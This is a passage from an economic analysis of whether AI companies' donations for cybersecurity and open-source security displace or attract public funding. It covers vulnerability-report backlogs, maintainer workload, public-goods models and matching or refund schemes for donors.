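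| Python Software Foundation | Foundation withdrew a $1.5 million application in October 2025 | Anthropic promised $1.5 million in January 2026 |
| CVE programme | Contract almost lapsed in April 2025, then continued | Programme has since sought a larger role for AI companies |

The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) for years provided much of the money for MS-ISAC's threat-sharing service. In March 2025 CISA cut about $10 million a year from the nonprofit that runs MS-ISAC and a sister body for election offices, saying the cut would remove duplication. CISA's remaining agreement with the nonprofit ended that September, and MS-ISAC then began charging members for services that had been free.

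OpenAI's pilot came almost a year later, so it did not cause the cut. Officials are also unlikely to have cut the money because they expected such help, since in March 2025 the first of the developers' 2026 programmes was still eleven months away.

The pilot also pays for different things than the federal grant did. OpenAI says it gives an initial group of public bodies and water systems access to Daybreak, training and practical help. Defenders learn to check which reported flaws are real, decide which matter most and organise the repairs. OpenAI gives no sum for the pilot and mentions no money for the center's own analysts. A legislator who wanted to restore the federal grant could fairly argue that nobody has replaced it.

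But the pilot could make that argument harder to win, because a colleague can reply that OpenAI is now helping. It could also affect local budgets. Members' fees have become important to MS-ISAC since the federal money ended, and many members are public bodies. A county that gets free access to Daybreak might decide it no longer needs to pay the fee. OpenAI's gift would then displace the county's spending and weaken the center OpenAI is working with. But if the pilot makes membership more attractive, fee income will rise.

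The Python Software Foundation's case is different because the government had not withdrawn its offer. The foundation had asked the National Science Foundation, the main American agency for funding basic science, for $1.5 million over two years. Most of the money would have paid for tools to check every new package on the Python Package Index, from which programmers download Python code. The application succeeded, but the terms barred the foundation from running programmes to promote diversity, equity and inclusion that the government considered illegal. The terms covered all of the foundation's work, and the government could have demanded the money back even after the foundation had spent it. The foundation's board chose to withdraw the application.

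In January 2026 Anthropic promised the same sum over the same period, and the foundation planned to spend part of it on the same kind of tool. Willison, who welcomed the gift and calls the withdrawal "our decision", quotes the foundation as saying the money will also support its general work, including grants to the Python community and running the package index. The security project may therefore get less than it would have from the federal grant.

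Whether Anthropic's gift added to total funding depends on what the National Science Foundation did with its $1.5 million. If it gave the money to another open-source project, the two projects together received $3 million, and Anthropic's gift displaced no public money. If the agency left the money unspent or used it for something else, Anthropic's gift only replaced public money, and total funding for open-source security stayed about where it would have been.

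The dates make it unlikely, but not impossible, that the gift caused the withdrawal. Talks usually begin well before a company announces a gift, and a board that expects other money can afford to turn down a grant. However, the foundation's stated reasons are enough on their own to explain its decision. Anthropic's support puts the foundation in a stronger position to refuse terms it dislikes in future, and public funding could then fall because the recipient no longer needs it.

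The CVE programme gives each publicly known software flaw a number so that people can be sure they are discussing the same one. wolfSSL's eight entries are in its register. The American government pays the nonprofit MITRE to run the programme. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract would run out the next day. CISA extended the contract by 11 months just in time, and some members of the programme's board announced a new foundation so that the programme would no longer depend on a single government.

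Here the threat of a public cut came first and led people to look for other backers. AI companies are obvious candidates because their models find so many flaws, which adds to the programme's work. They could give money or prepare accurate entries for the flaws they find, which would reduce MITRE's workload.

These two kinds of help could affect the public budget differently. If AI models double the number of reported flaws and the companies prepare the extra entries, the government can keep its payment the same and still get a complete register. If the companies pay cash into the programme, an agency looking for savings can cut its own payment by the same amount. A register that depends on the companies whose flaws it lists would also be less independent, which gives the government a reason to keep paying even when others offer to.

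A company's gift did not precede a budget cut in any of the three cases, so these cases are not evidence that AI developers have displaced public budgets so far. It is still unclear whether the gifts will make it harder to restore the lost money.

### A British fund that companies joined

In the United Kingdom's Alignment Project, public money attracted company money, an effect called crowding in. The AI Security Institute, a government body, set up the fund in July 2025 to pay for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. It started with £15 million from several backers, including Anthropic and AWS. OpenAI and Microsoft joined in February 2026, and the total reached £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI.

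The companies that joined later are better evidence of crowding in than the original funders. Anthropic and AWS may have agreed to give only because the government did, or the government may have gone ahead because they had agreed. OpenAI and Microsoft joined a fund that already existed and had a public body to run it. But they might have paid for similar research without the fund, and OpenAI's contribution could have replaced grants it would otherwise have made itself.

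Alignment research also differs from protecting water systems, but the arrangement may be useful for both, because a public body runs the fund and companies can add to it without setting up their own programmes. The British government's own contribution for each year, separate from the total, would be needed to tell whether the companies' money attracted more public money or replaced some of it.

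### Half-price sales to governments

A week after announcing its $1 billion programme, OpenAI agreed to sell AI to American governments at a discount. OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026) sets out the terms, which run from 1 October 2026 to the end of 2028. OpenAI waives the licence fee, normally $15 per user per month, for federal, state, local and tribal governments, and charges them half the usual price for usage. Every verified government body can also buy Daybreak Blue, the version for common defensive work, at half price. Daybreak Red, which offers more specialised models to approved organisations, is still sold at the full commercial price.

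The list value of such an offer is a poor measure of what the public saves. More than a million government employees already have access to ChatGPT, and the waived fee for a million users comes to $180 million a year. But the federal government had a special offer from the year before, so it would not have paid that sum without the new one.

A discount can raise public spending as well as lower it. Suppose a city would have bought $100,000 worth of AI at list price. With a half-price discount, it pays $50,000 for the same amount. But if the lower price leads it to use $300,000 worth, it pays $150,000, which is 50% more than it would have spent without the discount. In the budget this would look like crowding in. But the city may be using the models for tax forms, or paying for them by dropping another security supplier, so higher spending on AI doesn't necessarily mean better defence.

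If a city's subsidised access under the $1 billion programme runs out in March 2027, the discount lets it keep using Daybreak Blue at half price for another 21 months. This makes a sudden loss of protection less likely, but it can also turn a gift into a regular public payment to OpenAI. A researcher who sees the city's security budget rise in 2027 should therefore check how much of the increase goes to OpenAI.

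### The budget evidence that would settle it

The most useful records would come from the recipients. For each utility or local government, a researcher would need its own cash spending on security for several years before the gift, its planned spending for the next few years, and the amount of donated access it used. The records should list spending on staff, software and membership fees separately. Murray, Dieleman and colleagues (2013), in *More Data and Appropriate Statistical Methods Needed*, ask for similar detail on health aid, including where displaced money goes. The lack of such detail is one reason the dispute over health aid has lasted so long.

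Recipients and non-recipients must also be alike. If a developer helps the neediest utilities first, the recipients will spend less than other utilities. Roodman raised a similar objection to the health study. If more utilities apply than a programme can take, the donor could choose among equally suitable applicants by lottery. Any later difference in their budgets would then come from the gift or from chance.

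Such a study would need about 250 utilities with the gift and 250 without it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an average displacement of $10,000 per gift, if security budgets typically move up or down by $40,000 from year to year. A $1 billion programme could probably run a study of that size, though a small pilot could not.

Researchers can't assign national budgets by lottery, so they have to rely more on the written record. In 2021 Congress provided $1 billion over four years for grants to improve state and local cyber security. OpenAI's pledge is also nominally $1 billion, but it isn't in cash. If budget requests or committee reports cite the pledge as a reason not to renew the federal grants, that would be direct evidence of displacement. There would be evidence of crowding in if they instead cite flaws found with the donated models as a reason to spend more on repairs.

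MS-ISAC can also be roughly compared with its sister body for election offices, which lost federal support in the same March cut and does not appear in OpenAI's announcement of the pilot. If Congress restored money for the election body but not for MS-ISAC, the pilot might be part of the reason. But the politics of election security could also affect that decision, so the comparison would mean little unless officials said why they funded one and not the other.

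## How large is the shortfall, and for which kinds of defence?

In the simple model, the size of the shortfall depends on the largest donor's share of all the benefits. A developer that receives 5 percent of them funds 5 percent of the efficient level, as in the three-developer example. The two percentages match only because benefits there are logarithmic. Suppose more generally that the next dollar is worth an amount proportional to 1/Gᵏ, so that a higher k means faster diminishing returns. If the largest donor's share is s, then

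voluntary total ÷ efficient level = s^(1/k)

The table applies this to an efficient level of $200 million.

| Largest donor's share of benefits | Voluntary total, logarithmic benefits (k = 1) | Faster diminishing returns (k = 2) | Slower diminishing returns (k = ½) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 million | $20 million | $20,000 |
| 5% | $10 million | $45 million | $500,000 |
| 20% | $40 million | $89 million | $8 million |

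Even the most favourable case leaves more than half the efficient amount unfunded. But the totals range from $20,000 to $89 million, so the model gives a useful estimate only if someone can supply the share and the rate at which returns diminish.

Nobody knows what share of the benefit from defence actually goes to the developer that funds it. Calculating it would require knowing how much another dollar of defence lowers expected losses for the developer and for everyone else, which depends on the probability of attacks that have not happened yet. A developer could at least estimate its own lost sales and legal costs, but none appears to have published such an estimate.

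A developer's share of the benefits must also differ between kinds of defence. Anthropic says that the open-source projects it has scanned support much of the internet and much of its own infrastructure, and it has promised to scan any open-source package it adopts in future. It probably receives a much larger share of the benefits from securing that code than from making a pump controller safer. Its share is smaller still when the benefit is preventing a catastrophe that would cost more than the company is worth.

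A correct estimate might not stay correct for long, because the efficient level of defence also depends on the attackers. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* models a contest in which the attacker gives up if the defender's cost per dollar of benefit is lower than the attacker's. Otherwise, the defender has to make the greatest effort it can. If AI makes attacks cheaper, that can move a defender from the first case to the second, even though a working system is worth no more than before.

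The companies have earmarked about $50 million for open-source security. If this were the amount the logarithmic model predicts they would give voluntarily, the efficient level would be $5 billion if their share of the benefits were 1 percent, $1 billion if it were 5 percent and $250 million if it were 20 percent. Even this wide range is unreliable, because most of the $50 million is credits valued at list price, and because companies that also give to attract customers or improve their reputation give more than their share of the benefits would justify.

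### What open-source software is worth

Research on the value of the software itself offers a possible check on these figures. In 2024 Manuel Hoffmann, Frank Nagle and Yanuo Zhou estimated that rewriting the most widely used open-source software once would cost $4.15 billion. They put its value to the companies that use it at $8.8 trillion, about 2,100 times as much. *The Economic Value of Open Source Software Contributions* (Wladawsky-Berger, 2026) puts that value between $2.6 trillion and $13.2 trillion, depending on the assumptions.

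The ratio between the two figures, about 2,000 to 1, mostly reflects how many companies share each software package, not how far society underfunds it. As Whitacre (2024) explains in *Questioning “The Value of Open Source Software”*, the researchers reached the larger figure by multiplying the cost of writing each package by the number of companies that use it, as if every company would have to write its own copy. If 2,000 companies use a library that cost $1 million to write, the ratio is 2,000, even if the library is finished and more spending on it would achieve nothing.

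Whether defence is underfunded depends on what an additional dollar would achieve. The study also estimates the value of software that already works, whereas societal defence is about keeping software secure. The cost of writing a program is a poor predictor of the cost of protecting it.

Whitacre objects that without free software, companies would mostly buy programs rather than write their own. The researchers consider this case in an appendix, where one firm rewrites each package and charges for it. The total is then $177 million, about 50,000 times less than $8.8 trillion. Whitacre prefers the lower figure, though it may understate the value, since buyers often gain more from a product than they pay for it. The difference shows how much the estimate depends on what companies would otherwise have done.

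A Linux Foundation survey comes closer to measuring what companies gain by contributing. Its 567 respondents reported that contributing to open-source projects brought their own organisations benefits worth, on average, 2.5 times the cost. If the next dollar brought a similar return, companies could profit by giving more, and part of the shortfall would be a business mistake rather than free riding. But the figure is an average over all their contributions, the respondents estimated it themselves, and the Linux Foundation depends on such contributions.

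### How separate efforts combine

Every estimate so far assumes that contributions add up, so a dollar from one donor does as much as a dollar from another. Some kinds of defence don't work that way. In 1983, the economist Jack Hirshleifer compared three ways efforts can combine, and Varian applied them to computer security. A fourth way, the threshold, is common in projects with high start-up costs. In the table, xᵢ is the effort of party i and G is the resulting level of defence.

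| Kind of good | Level of defence | Who sets the level |
|---|---|---|
| Total-effort | G = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ | The party that gains most per dollar of cost |
| Best-shot | G = the largest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | Usually the same party |
| Weakest-link | G = the smallest of x₁, x₂, …, xₙ | The party that gains least per dollar of cost |
| Threshold | G = 1 if x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≥ T, otherwise 0 | Any party whose contribution decides whether the total reaches T |

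In Varian's model, party i gains vᵢ if the system works and pays cᵢ for each unit of effort. Acting alone, it stops when the increase in the chance of success from one more unit, multiplied by vᵢ, no longer covers cᵢ. Parties with a higher ratio of vᵢ to cᵢ therefore want more defence. When success depends on the sum of the parties' efforts, the party with the highest ratio does all the work. That party may be a company with a great deal at stake, even if another could do the work more cheaply.

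The size of the shortfall depends on how efforts combine. In the earlier example, three developers have stakes of 10, 6 and 4, and we leave out the rest of society for now. If efforts add up, or if only the largest counts, one developer provides 10 and the efficient level is 20. If only the smallest effort counts, no developer gains by doing more than the one with a stake of 4, so each provides at most 4. Raising the level now requires all three to do more, so each further unit costs three times as much and the efficient level falls to 20/3, or about 6.7. The developers reach at most 60 percent of that level, compared with 50 percent in the first two cases. If their stakes were equal, they could reach all of it.

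They might also do worse than 4. If each expects the others to provide 1, each provides 1, because nobody gains by doing more alone. Varian shows that this problem disappears when the parties act in turn and can see what the others did, because an early mover can count on the rest to match it.

The shortfall in weakest-link goods is much larger when outsiders benefit too. Including society's stake of 180 raises the efficient level to 200/3, or about 66.7, from each developer, but they still provide at most 4. Free riding is mild only if those who make the effort also receive most of the benefit.

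When donors' incomes matter, best-shot goods can receive less funding than total-effort goods. In the two-donor example, with incomes of 60 and 40, the donors together gave 33.3. If only the larger gift counts, either the richer donor gives 30 and the poorer nothing, or the poorer gives 20 and the richer nothing. Both outcomes are stable, so each donor has a reason to hold out for the other to pay. In a laboratory experiment where players moved in turn, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989, *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*) found that players free-rode least when the smallest effort counted and most when the largest did, as the theory predicts.

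A threshold good is usually either fully funded or not provided at all. In the example of the repair centre that cost 30 to open, donors might share the cost or all give nothing. If contributions are only just enough to keep such a project running, it closes as soon as one donor leaves.

### Which tasks fit which rule

Finding a flaw in shared code is close to a best-shot good, because once one company has found and reported it, a second report adds almost nothing. The search by Anthropic's strongest model mattered for wolfSSL because it found what months of testing with other models had missed. Searching is also cheap enough that a developer may pay for it out of self-interest.

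Fixing many flaws is a total-effort good. A hundred engineers can repair more flaws than ten can, and each flaw that one engineer repairs leaves one fewer for the others. But engineers are only partly interchangeable, since a newcomer may need weeks to learn a complicated project, and its maintainers still have to check the newcomer's work.

A fix protects only the systems that have installed it. When many organisations share a network, an attacker may need only one that hasn't, so installation is close to the weakest-link case. If each of 100 connected systems has an independent 99 percent chance of having installed a fix, the chance that all of them have is 37 percent. If each system's chance is 99.9 percent, the combined chance is 90 percent. Varian finds that when the parties' costs differ, weakest-link systems become less reliable as they grow, because a larger group is more likely to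 include a party with a very high cost of effort.

The protection of utilities may therefore depend on a small water system with no security staff. A large bank connected to it could gain more by helping it than by further improving its own defences. Real networks are only partly weakest-link goods, because operators can isolate a failed part and a break-in at one water company doesn't automatically stop others from operating.

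A network that watches for new diseases needs a minimum level of funding before it can detect outbreaks early enough to be useful. Suppose that minimum is $20 million a year, which pays for a laboratory, trained staff and a basic set of collection sites. If four donors give $4 million each, their $16 million achieves very little. Beyond $20 million, each new site helps to detect outbreaks sooner, and the network becomes more like a total-effort good. A donor willing to pay for an extra site may therefore help only once the network can afford its laboratory.

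### The backlog of unfixed flaws

Anthropic's open-source programme offers the best data on how far fixing vulnerabilities lags behind finding them. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) recorded the public figures for 22 May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated them to 2 November.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported privately to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
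| Open-source projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share with a known patch | 6% | 12% |
| Flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The number of flaws without a patch almost tripled, even though the share with one doubled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 149 flaws a week and maintainers patched about 23. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing new.

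By November the models had found 37,966 possible flaws, and 5,087 of them had reached maintainers. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of the 37,966 and confirmed 6,009 as real. Only 1,862 of the flaws that reached maintainers had gone through this review. Anthropic sent the other 3,225 directly, and some of them may be false alarms.

The figures err in both directions. Anthropic may miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and maintainers had had little time to patch many of the flaws reported in October. But users may not have installed the patches that were released. Double counting also inflated the number of reports. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the November total was lower than October's because many reported flaws turned out to duplicate Anthropic's own findings.

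Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, gives a much lower figure of 217 fixes. The security company VulnCheck reached it by counting the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, while the dashboard's 629 covers every patch Anthropic knows of. Both counts are far below the number of findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) adds that Anthropic had recorded only 15 more fixes since September, against nearly 12,000 more findings.

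The number of flaws is a poor measure of the danger they pose. VulnCheck traced 442 entries in the public register of flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two of them. The maintainers of curl, a data-transfer tool with billions of installations, decided that 19 of 34 published reports from OSS Scanner did not describe security flaws. curl's lead developer writes in *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (Stenberg, 2026) that new findings tend to be less serious than earlier ones. If so, the benefit of clearing the backlog is smaller than its length suggests, although a few of the unfixed flaws could still be as serious as wolfSSL's.

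The deadline for fixing security flaws may soon get shorter. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a 30-day disclosure period for high- and critical-severity flaws from January 2027, instead of the usual 90 days. Shorter deadlines may speed up repairs at projects with paid staff, but at a project with two volunteers, attackers could learn the details before a patch exists.

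### Why more reports can mean fewer fixes

Maintainers' labour is the main constraint. In March a security official told Axios that a popular project used to receive two or three reports a week, but some projects now received hundreds at once. In a Linux Foundation survey, maintainers of large projects named burnout as their top concern (Zorz, 2026, *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects*). Much important code also depends on very few people. For example, a small number of volunteers maintain PHP, a programming language behind nearly 70 percent of websites (Quintin, 2026, *The Vulnerability Apocalypse and Why We Should Fund Open Source*). Many of those websites went down in October.

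Reports take up the same hours that fixes need. Stenberg says that assessing a report takes hours or days, while the repair itself is usually quick once a maintainer has confirmed the flaw. Let R be the number of reports, all of them real, H the maintainers' hours, t the hours needed to assess a report and f the hours needed for a fix. If the maintainers read every report, then

fixes = the smaller of R and (H − tR)/f

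If the maintainers have 100 hours a month and need four hours to assess a report and one hour to fix a flaw, they can assess 20 reports and fix all 20 flaws. If 22 reports arrive, assessing them takes 88 hours and leaves time for only 12 fixes. With 25 reports, assessment takes the whole month and they fix nothing. In practice they would stop assessing reports before that, but they might then miss the one describing the worst flaw.

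A donor who pays for finding more flaws at such a project adds no protection and may reduce it. Stenberg quotes an example from Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a large business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, reviewing them would cost $128,000 before anyone fixed a flaw. Contrast sells security products, and a business application is not a volunteer project, but even a tenth of that labour would cost 40 times as much as the scan.

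Gifts earmarked for open-source security, by contrast, include about two dollars in credits for every dollar in cash. The cash total may also count $2.5 million twice. Zemlin (2026), in *Introducing Project Glasswing*, says that $2.5 million of Anthropic's $4 million went to Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation through the Linux Foundation. These bodies also manage the $12.5 million March grant, which would divide exactly into five shares of $2.5 million. If Anthropic counted the same money in both announcements, the companies' cash for open-source work totals $14 million instead of $16.5 million.

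Credits do help if models take over some of the maintainers' work. In the example, a model that cut the time to assess a report from four hours to one would let the same team deal with 50 flaws a month instead of 20. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a similar effort by GitHub and Microsoft, a pilot that reduced thousands of raw AI findings to 99 checked reports for six projects. Models can also write patches, some of which the Linux developer Greg Kroah-Hartman described to Zemlin as "pretty good".

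Someone who knows the code still has to accept an AI-written patch. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) makes this point about the Defender Advantage Fund, whose model credits help only projects that already have people to use them. The difference between credits and cash would matter less if maintainers trusted AI patches enough to accept most of them after a short check.

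Organisations that fix their own code are much faster. Business customers used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, and Anthropic says it has fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. These are different kinds of flaws, so the totals are not directly comparable with the 629 patches. But Anthropic and these customers have paid staff with authority over the code, and they receive most of the benefit themselves. Fixes to code that is a public good are slower, and they depend on volunteers whose work benefits other people.

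### When giving goes beyond the efficient level

The backlog also suggests that voluntary giving can be too large in one place and too small in another. In May, Linux's creator, Linus Torvalds, complained that the project's security list had become almost unmanageable, partly because people were running the same AI tools on the same code. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* quotes him as calling the private list a waste of time for everyone involved. Stenberg describes duplicates at curl too. VulnCheck's count of roughly 1,654 duplicates is weaker evidence of this problem, because "duplicate" in Anthropic's ledger means overlap among Anthropic's own findings, not with another company's.

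Duplication can occur even if each company cares only about the result. Suppose one scan would find every flaw in a library, costs the developer that runs it 1 and is worth 10 to each of three developers. One scan is enough if they can agree on who runs it. Without an agreement, in one equilibrium each developer scans with a probability of 68 percent, which means about two scans on average and a 3 percent chance that nobody scans. A desire for publicity would make duplication more likely, since each company can announce only the flaws its own model found.

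A second scan is wasteful only if it finds the same flaws as the first. If three different models would each independently find 60 percent of the flaws, two together would find 84 percent and all three would find 94 percent. The third scan may still be worthwhile for a cryptography library that billions of devices use, but it would rarely be if all three companies ran similar models and sent every result to the same two volunteers.

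Having several searchers can also make each one less careful. Cheng (2005), in *Redundancy and Reliability*, shows that a system with more backups can be less reliable because the people responsible rely on one another. For example, a company that knows it is searching alone might search hard enough to find 90 percent of the flaws. If two companies rely on each other and each finds only 60 percent, together they find at most 84 percent.

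Altruism can also, in theory, lead to too much of a public good. Banerjee's *Contribution to a public good with altruistic preferences* models donors who care about other people's whole standard of living, including what those people can spend on themselves. Rich donors who can't give money to the poor directly may help them by paying for more of the public good. Banerjee finds that the total can then exceed what a planner acting for the whole group would choose, but only if some people benefit without contributing. When everyone contributes, the total is always too low.

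Suppose one person has an income of 100 and four others have 4 each. Each person's own utility is the square root of the product of their private spending and total defence spending. The rich person also values each other person's utility half as much as their own. The rich person then spends about 62 on defence, more than the 58 a planner would spend if they could redistribute everyone's money. The planner would leave each person 11.6 for private spending.

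But if the planner couldn't move private income either, the best level of defence would be about 71, and the rich person's 62 would again be too little. The rich person therefore overprovides only in comparison with what a planner who could give the poor cash would choose. Banerjee likewise finds that allowing direct transfers may prevent overprovision when incomes are very unequal.

This is unlikely to lead AI developers to fund too much defence. They would do so only if they cared strongly about the general welfare of the people they protect and had no other way to help them. A developer that cared this much about a poor town could instead send it money, which the town could spend on a technician, a new pump or a school.

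## Can voluntary giving be organised to close the gap?

In the standard model, donors give too little because each decides alone, so the natural remedy is an agreement between them. Economists have designed several kinds of agreement and tested some with students and households. The agreements differ mainly in what stops a donor from backing out and how much taxpayers have to pay.

### What the developers could agree on

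In the three-developer example, the first developer gives $10 million, the other two give nothing, and the efficient level is $200 million. Suppose the three instead agree to split the cost of every dollar of defence, with the first paying 50 cents, the second 30 and the third 20. A developer that values total defence at a ln G and pays a share s of the cost wants spending to rise until a/G equals s, which means a total of a/s:

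10/0.5 = 6/0.3 = 4/0.2 = 20

All three now want a total of $20 million, the amount they would give if they acted as a single donor. That is twice the voluntary total and the best they can do for themselves, but only a tenth of the efficient level, because the other beneficiaries are not part of the deal.

Even this modest deal would be hard to agree on. The first developer pays for $10 million of defence whether or not the others join, so the second would pay $6 million for an increase worth $4.2 million to it, and the third would pay $4 million for an increase worth $2.8 million to it. If the deal instead split only the cost of the second $10 million, in the same proportions, all three would gain.

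| Developer (figures in $ million) | Pays with no deal | Pays if they split all 20 | Gain or loss | Pays if they split only the extra 10 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 10 | +6.9 | 15 | +1.9 |
| Second | 0 | 6 | −1.8 | 3 | +1.2 |
| Third | 0 | 4 | −1.2 | 2 | +0.8 |

The first developer then pays three-quarters of the bill, though it receives only half of the developers' benefit.

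### Pledges that bind only if others pay

The developers also need a way to stop one another from signing and then not paying. Many crowdfunding sites use a target with refunds, where the organiser collects pledges, goes ahead if they reach the target, and otherwise returns all the money. Bagnoli and Lipman (1989), in *Provision of Public Goods*, proved that this rule can eliminate free riding.

Bagnoli and Lipman's reasoning can be illustrated with two neighbours and a streetlight that costs $1 and is worth 60 cents to each of them. If offers are refunded when they total less than $1, a neighbour can offer 50 cents without risking losing it for nothing. Neither neighbour would sensibly offer more than 60 cents, so each knows that the light can't be bought unless they offer at least 40 cents. Both therefore offer between 40 and 60 cents, and the light goes up. Bagnoli and Lipman show that,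 once players rule out offers that could never serve them well, every equilibrium that survives small mistakes is efficient.

Suppose the first developer has already given its $10 million and a fund asks for exactly $10 million more. Reaching the target is worth $6.9 million, $4.2 million and $2.8 million to the three developers. The total of $13.9 million exceeds the amount needed, so the fund should succeed. If a developer trims its pledge by a dollar, it loses the whole $10 million of extra defence, rather than the dollar's worth it would lose under ordinary giving. The theory doesn't determine how much each developer pays. The third might pledge nothing, since the increase is worth $11.1 million to the other two, enough for them to fund it alone.

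A fundraiser could ask for more than the developers would choose to give. If the request were all-or-nothing, for $25 million on top of the first $10 million, the group would be slightly better off accepting than having no fund. That would bring the total to $35 million, which is less than a fifth of the efficient level. The request would work only if the developers believed that the fundraiser would turn down anything less.

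The rule works less well when more money buys more of the good. In another of Bagnoli and Lipman's examples, two neighbours each value a first streetlight at $1 and a second at 70 cents. One light costs $1 and two cost $2.30. They should buy both, because the second is worth $1.40 to the pair and adds $1.30 to the cost. But at least one neighbour must then pay $1.15 or more, and that neighbour can offer $1 less and lose only the second light, which they value at 70 cents. Raising the money in rounds, each with its own target, solves this problem. A defence fund could raise money for one team of engineers, then for a second.

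Bagnoli and Lipman also assume that all donors know how much the others value the good. AI developers don't know this about one another, and each might lower its pledge in the hope that a rival cares more.

In laboratory experiments, refunds mostly have the effects that theory predicts. *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving* (List and Lucking-Reiley, 2002) reports that Mark Bagnoli and Michael McKee tested the rule in 1991 and found that it led to efficient provision. Three other teams found higher contributions in games with refunds than in games without them, though one team's difference was not statistically significant. Rondeau, Schulze and Poe (1999), in *Voluntary revelation of the demand for public goods*, imitated field conditions in an experiment with a single round and a rebate of any excess contributions. They found that a group's offers could add up to roughly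 what the good was worth to its members.

Real fundraising has been less encouraging. List and Lucking-Reiley wrote to 3,000 fairly wealthy households in central Florida that had given to charity before. They divided the households into six groups of 500 and asked each group to help buy a $3,000 computer for a university research centre. The letters differed in how much of the price the centre already had, and in whether it would return the money if the group missed its target.

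| Share already funded | Still needed | Raised without refund promise | Raised with refund promise | Kept after refunds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,700 | $202 | $379 | $0 |
| 33% | $2,000 | $805 | $863 | $0 |
| 67% | $1,000 | $1,485 | $1,775 | $1,775 |

The promise of a refund raised total donations by 21 percent, by increasing the size of gifts rather than the number of donors. Starting with more of the money already secured had a far bigger effect. But two of the three refund campaigns missed their targets and had to return the cheques, so the centre kept $1,775 from the groups with a refund promise and $2,492 from the groups without one. Refunds protect donors but put the cause at risk, because an organiser who sets the target too high can end up with nothing.

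The rule might suit AI developers better than households, because a company in a group of five can expect its contribution to decide whether the group reaches its target, while a household in a group of 500 hardly can. This is only an inference from the theory, since these experiments didn't include companies.

### Donors who subsidise one another

A donor can also promise to pay part of a rival's gifts. In *Sequential Provision of Public Goods*, Varian (1990) starts with two identical donors. If one gives directly, a dollar of defence costs it a dollar. If it offers to cover 10 percent of the other's gifts, a dollar of defence costs it ten cents. The other donor reasons the same way, so both raise their offers until giving through the other is no cheaper than giving directly, which happens when each covers half of the other's gifts. Varian proves that, for two donors whose demand doesn't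 depend on income, these subsidies lead to the total that is best for the pair, and that the game has no other equilibrium.

With only the first two developers, the first would cover 62.5 percent of the second's gifts and the second would cover 37.5 percent of the first's. Gifts would total 16, of which the first would pay 10 and the second 6, whichever of them gave.

The first developer gets $16 million worth of defence for the $10 million it would have spent anyway. The second is about $3.2 million worse off than when it paid nothing. Withdrawing its own subsidy wouldn't help, because with 62.5 percent of its costs covered, it would choose to fund the whole $16 million itself and still pay $6 million. It can avoid the loss only by refusing the first developer's offer before the game begins, which a voluntary scheme can't prevent. Faias and colleagues report a related result by Liu, that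 small matching grants are certain to benefit everyone only if everyone already contributes.

For larger groups, Varian describes a scheme in which donors set prices for one another's gifts and pay a penalty that depends on how much the prices differ. In theory, this leads to an efficient total of giving, but somebody would have to collect the penalties.

The order in which donors commit also affects the total. Suppose each developer can give only once and the largest goes first. It gives nothing, because it would rather have a little defence for free than pay for 10. The second does the same, and the third gives 4, so the total falls from 10 to 4. If the smallest goes first instead, the two smaller developers give nothing and the largest gives its usual 10. Fundraisers usually begin with the largest donor. This makes sense for a project with a start-up cost, but it is risky when a company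 can credibly announce that it has finished giving.

### Matching with public money

A government could instead match what developers give. With a one-for-one match, each dollar from the first developer buys two dollars of defence, so it gives until 2 × 10/G equals 1. The total is again 20, half from the developer and half from taxpayers.

With logarithmic benefits, the first developer gives $10 million at any match rate. Reaching $200 million would therefore require $19 of public money for each private dollar, and taxpayers would cover $190 million, or 95 percent of the cost. If the developers first agreed to act as a group, they would give $20 million and taxpayers $180 million. Either way, this would be a public programme, with at least 90 percent of its funding coming from compulsory taxes.

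Matching would cost taxpayers less if it made donors give more of their own money. *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?* (Karlan and List, 2007) tested this on 50,083 past supporters of an American civil liberties organisation. A third received an ordinary appeal, and the rest were told that another member would add $1, $2 or $3 to each dollar they gave.

| Offer | Donors' own gifts per letter | Matching money per letter |
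|---|---|---|
| No match | $0.81 | none |
| $1 for each $1 | $0.94 | $0.94 |
| $2 for each $1 | $1.03 | $2.05 |
| $3 for each $1 | $0.94 | $2.82 |

Overall, the offer of a match raised donors' own gifts by 19 percent and the share of people who gave by 22 percent. Larger matches worked no better than one-for-one, so a dollar of matching money brought in about 13 cents of extra private money at one-for-one but only about 4 cents at three-for-one. The effect came almost entirely from states that had voted for George W. Bush in 2004, where gifts per letter rose by 55 percent. The lower price of giving can't alone explain that pattern, since a match changes the price equally in every state.

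Epperson and Reif (2019), in *Matching Subsidies and Voluntary Contributions*, found that matching also raised donors' own giving in most field experiments, in one case by 50 percent with a match of only 50 cents per dollar. But they warn that some of the increase may come out of later gifts. In a Zurich experiment that Karlan and List describe, students who had received a match gave less in the long run than students who had not.

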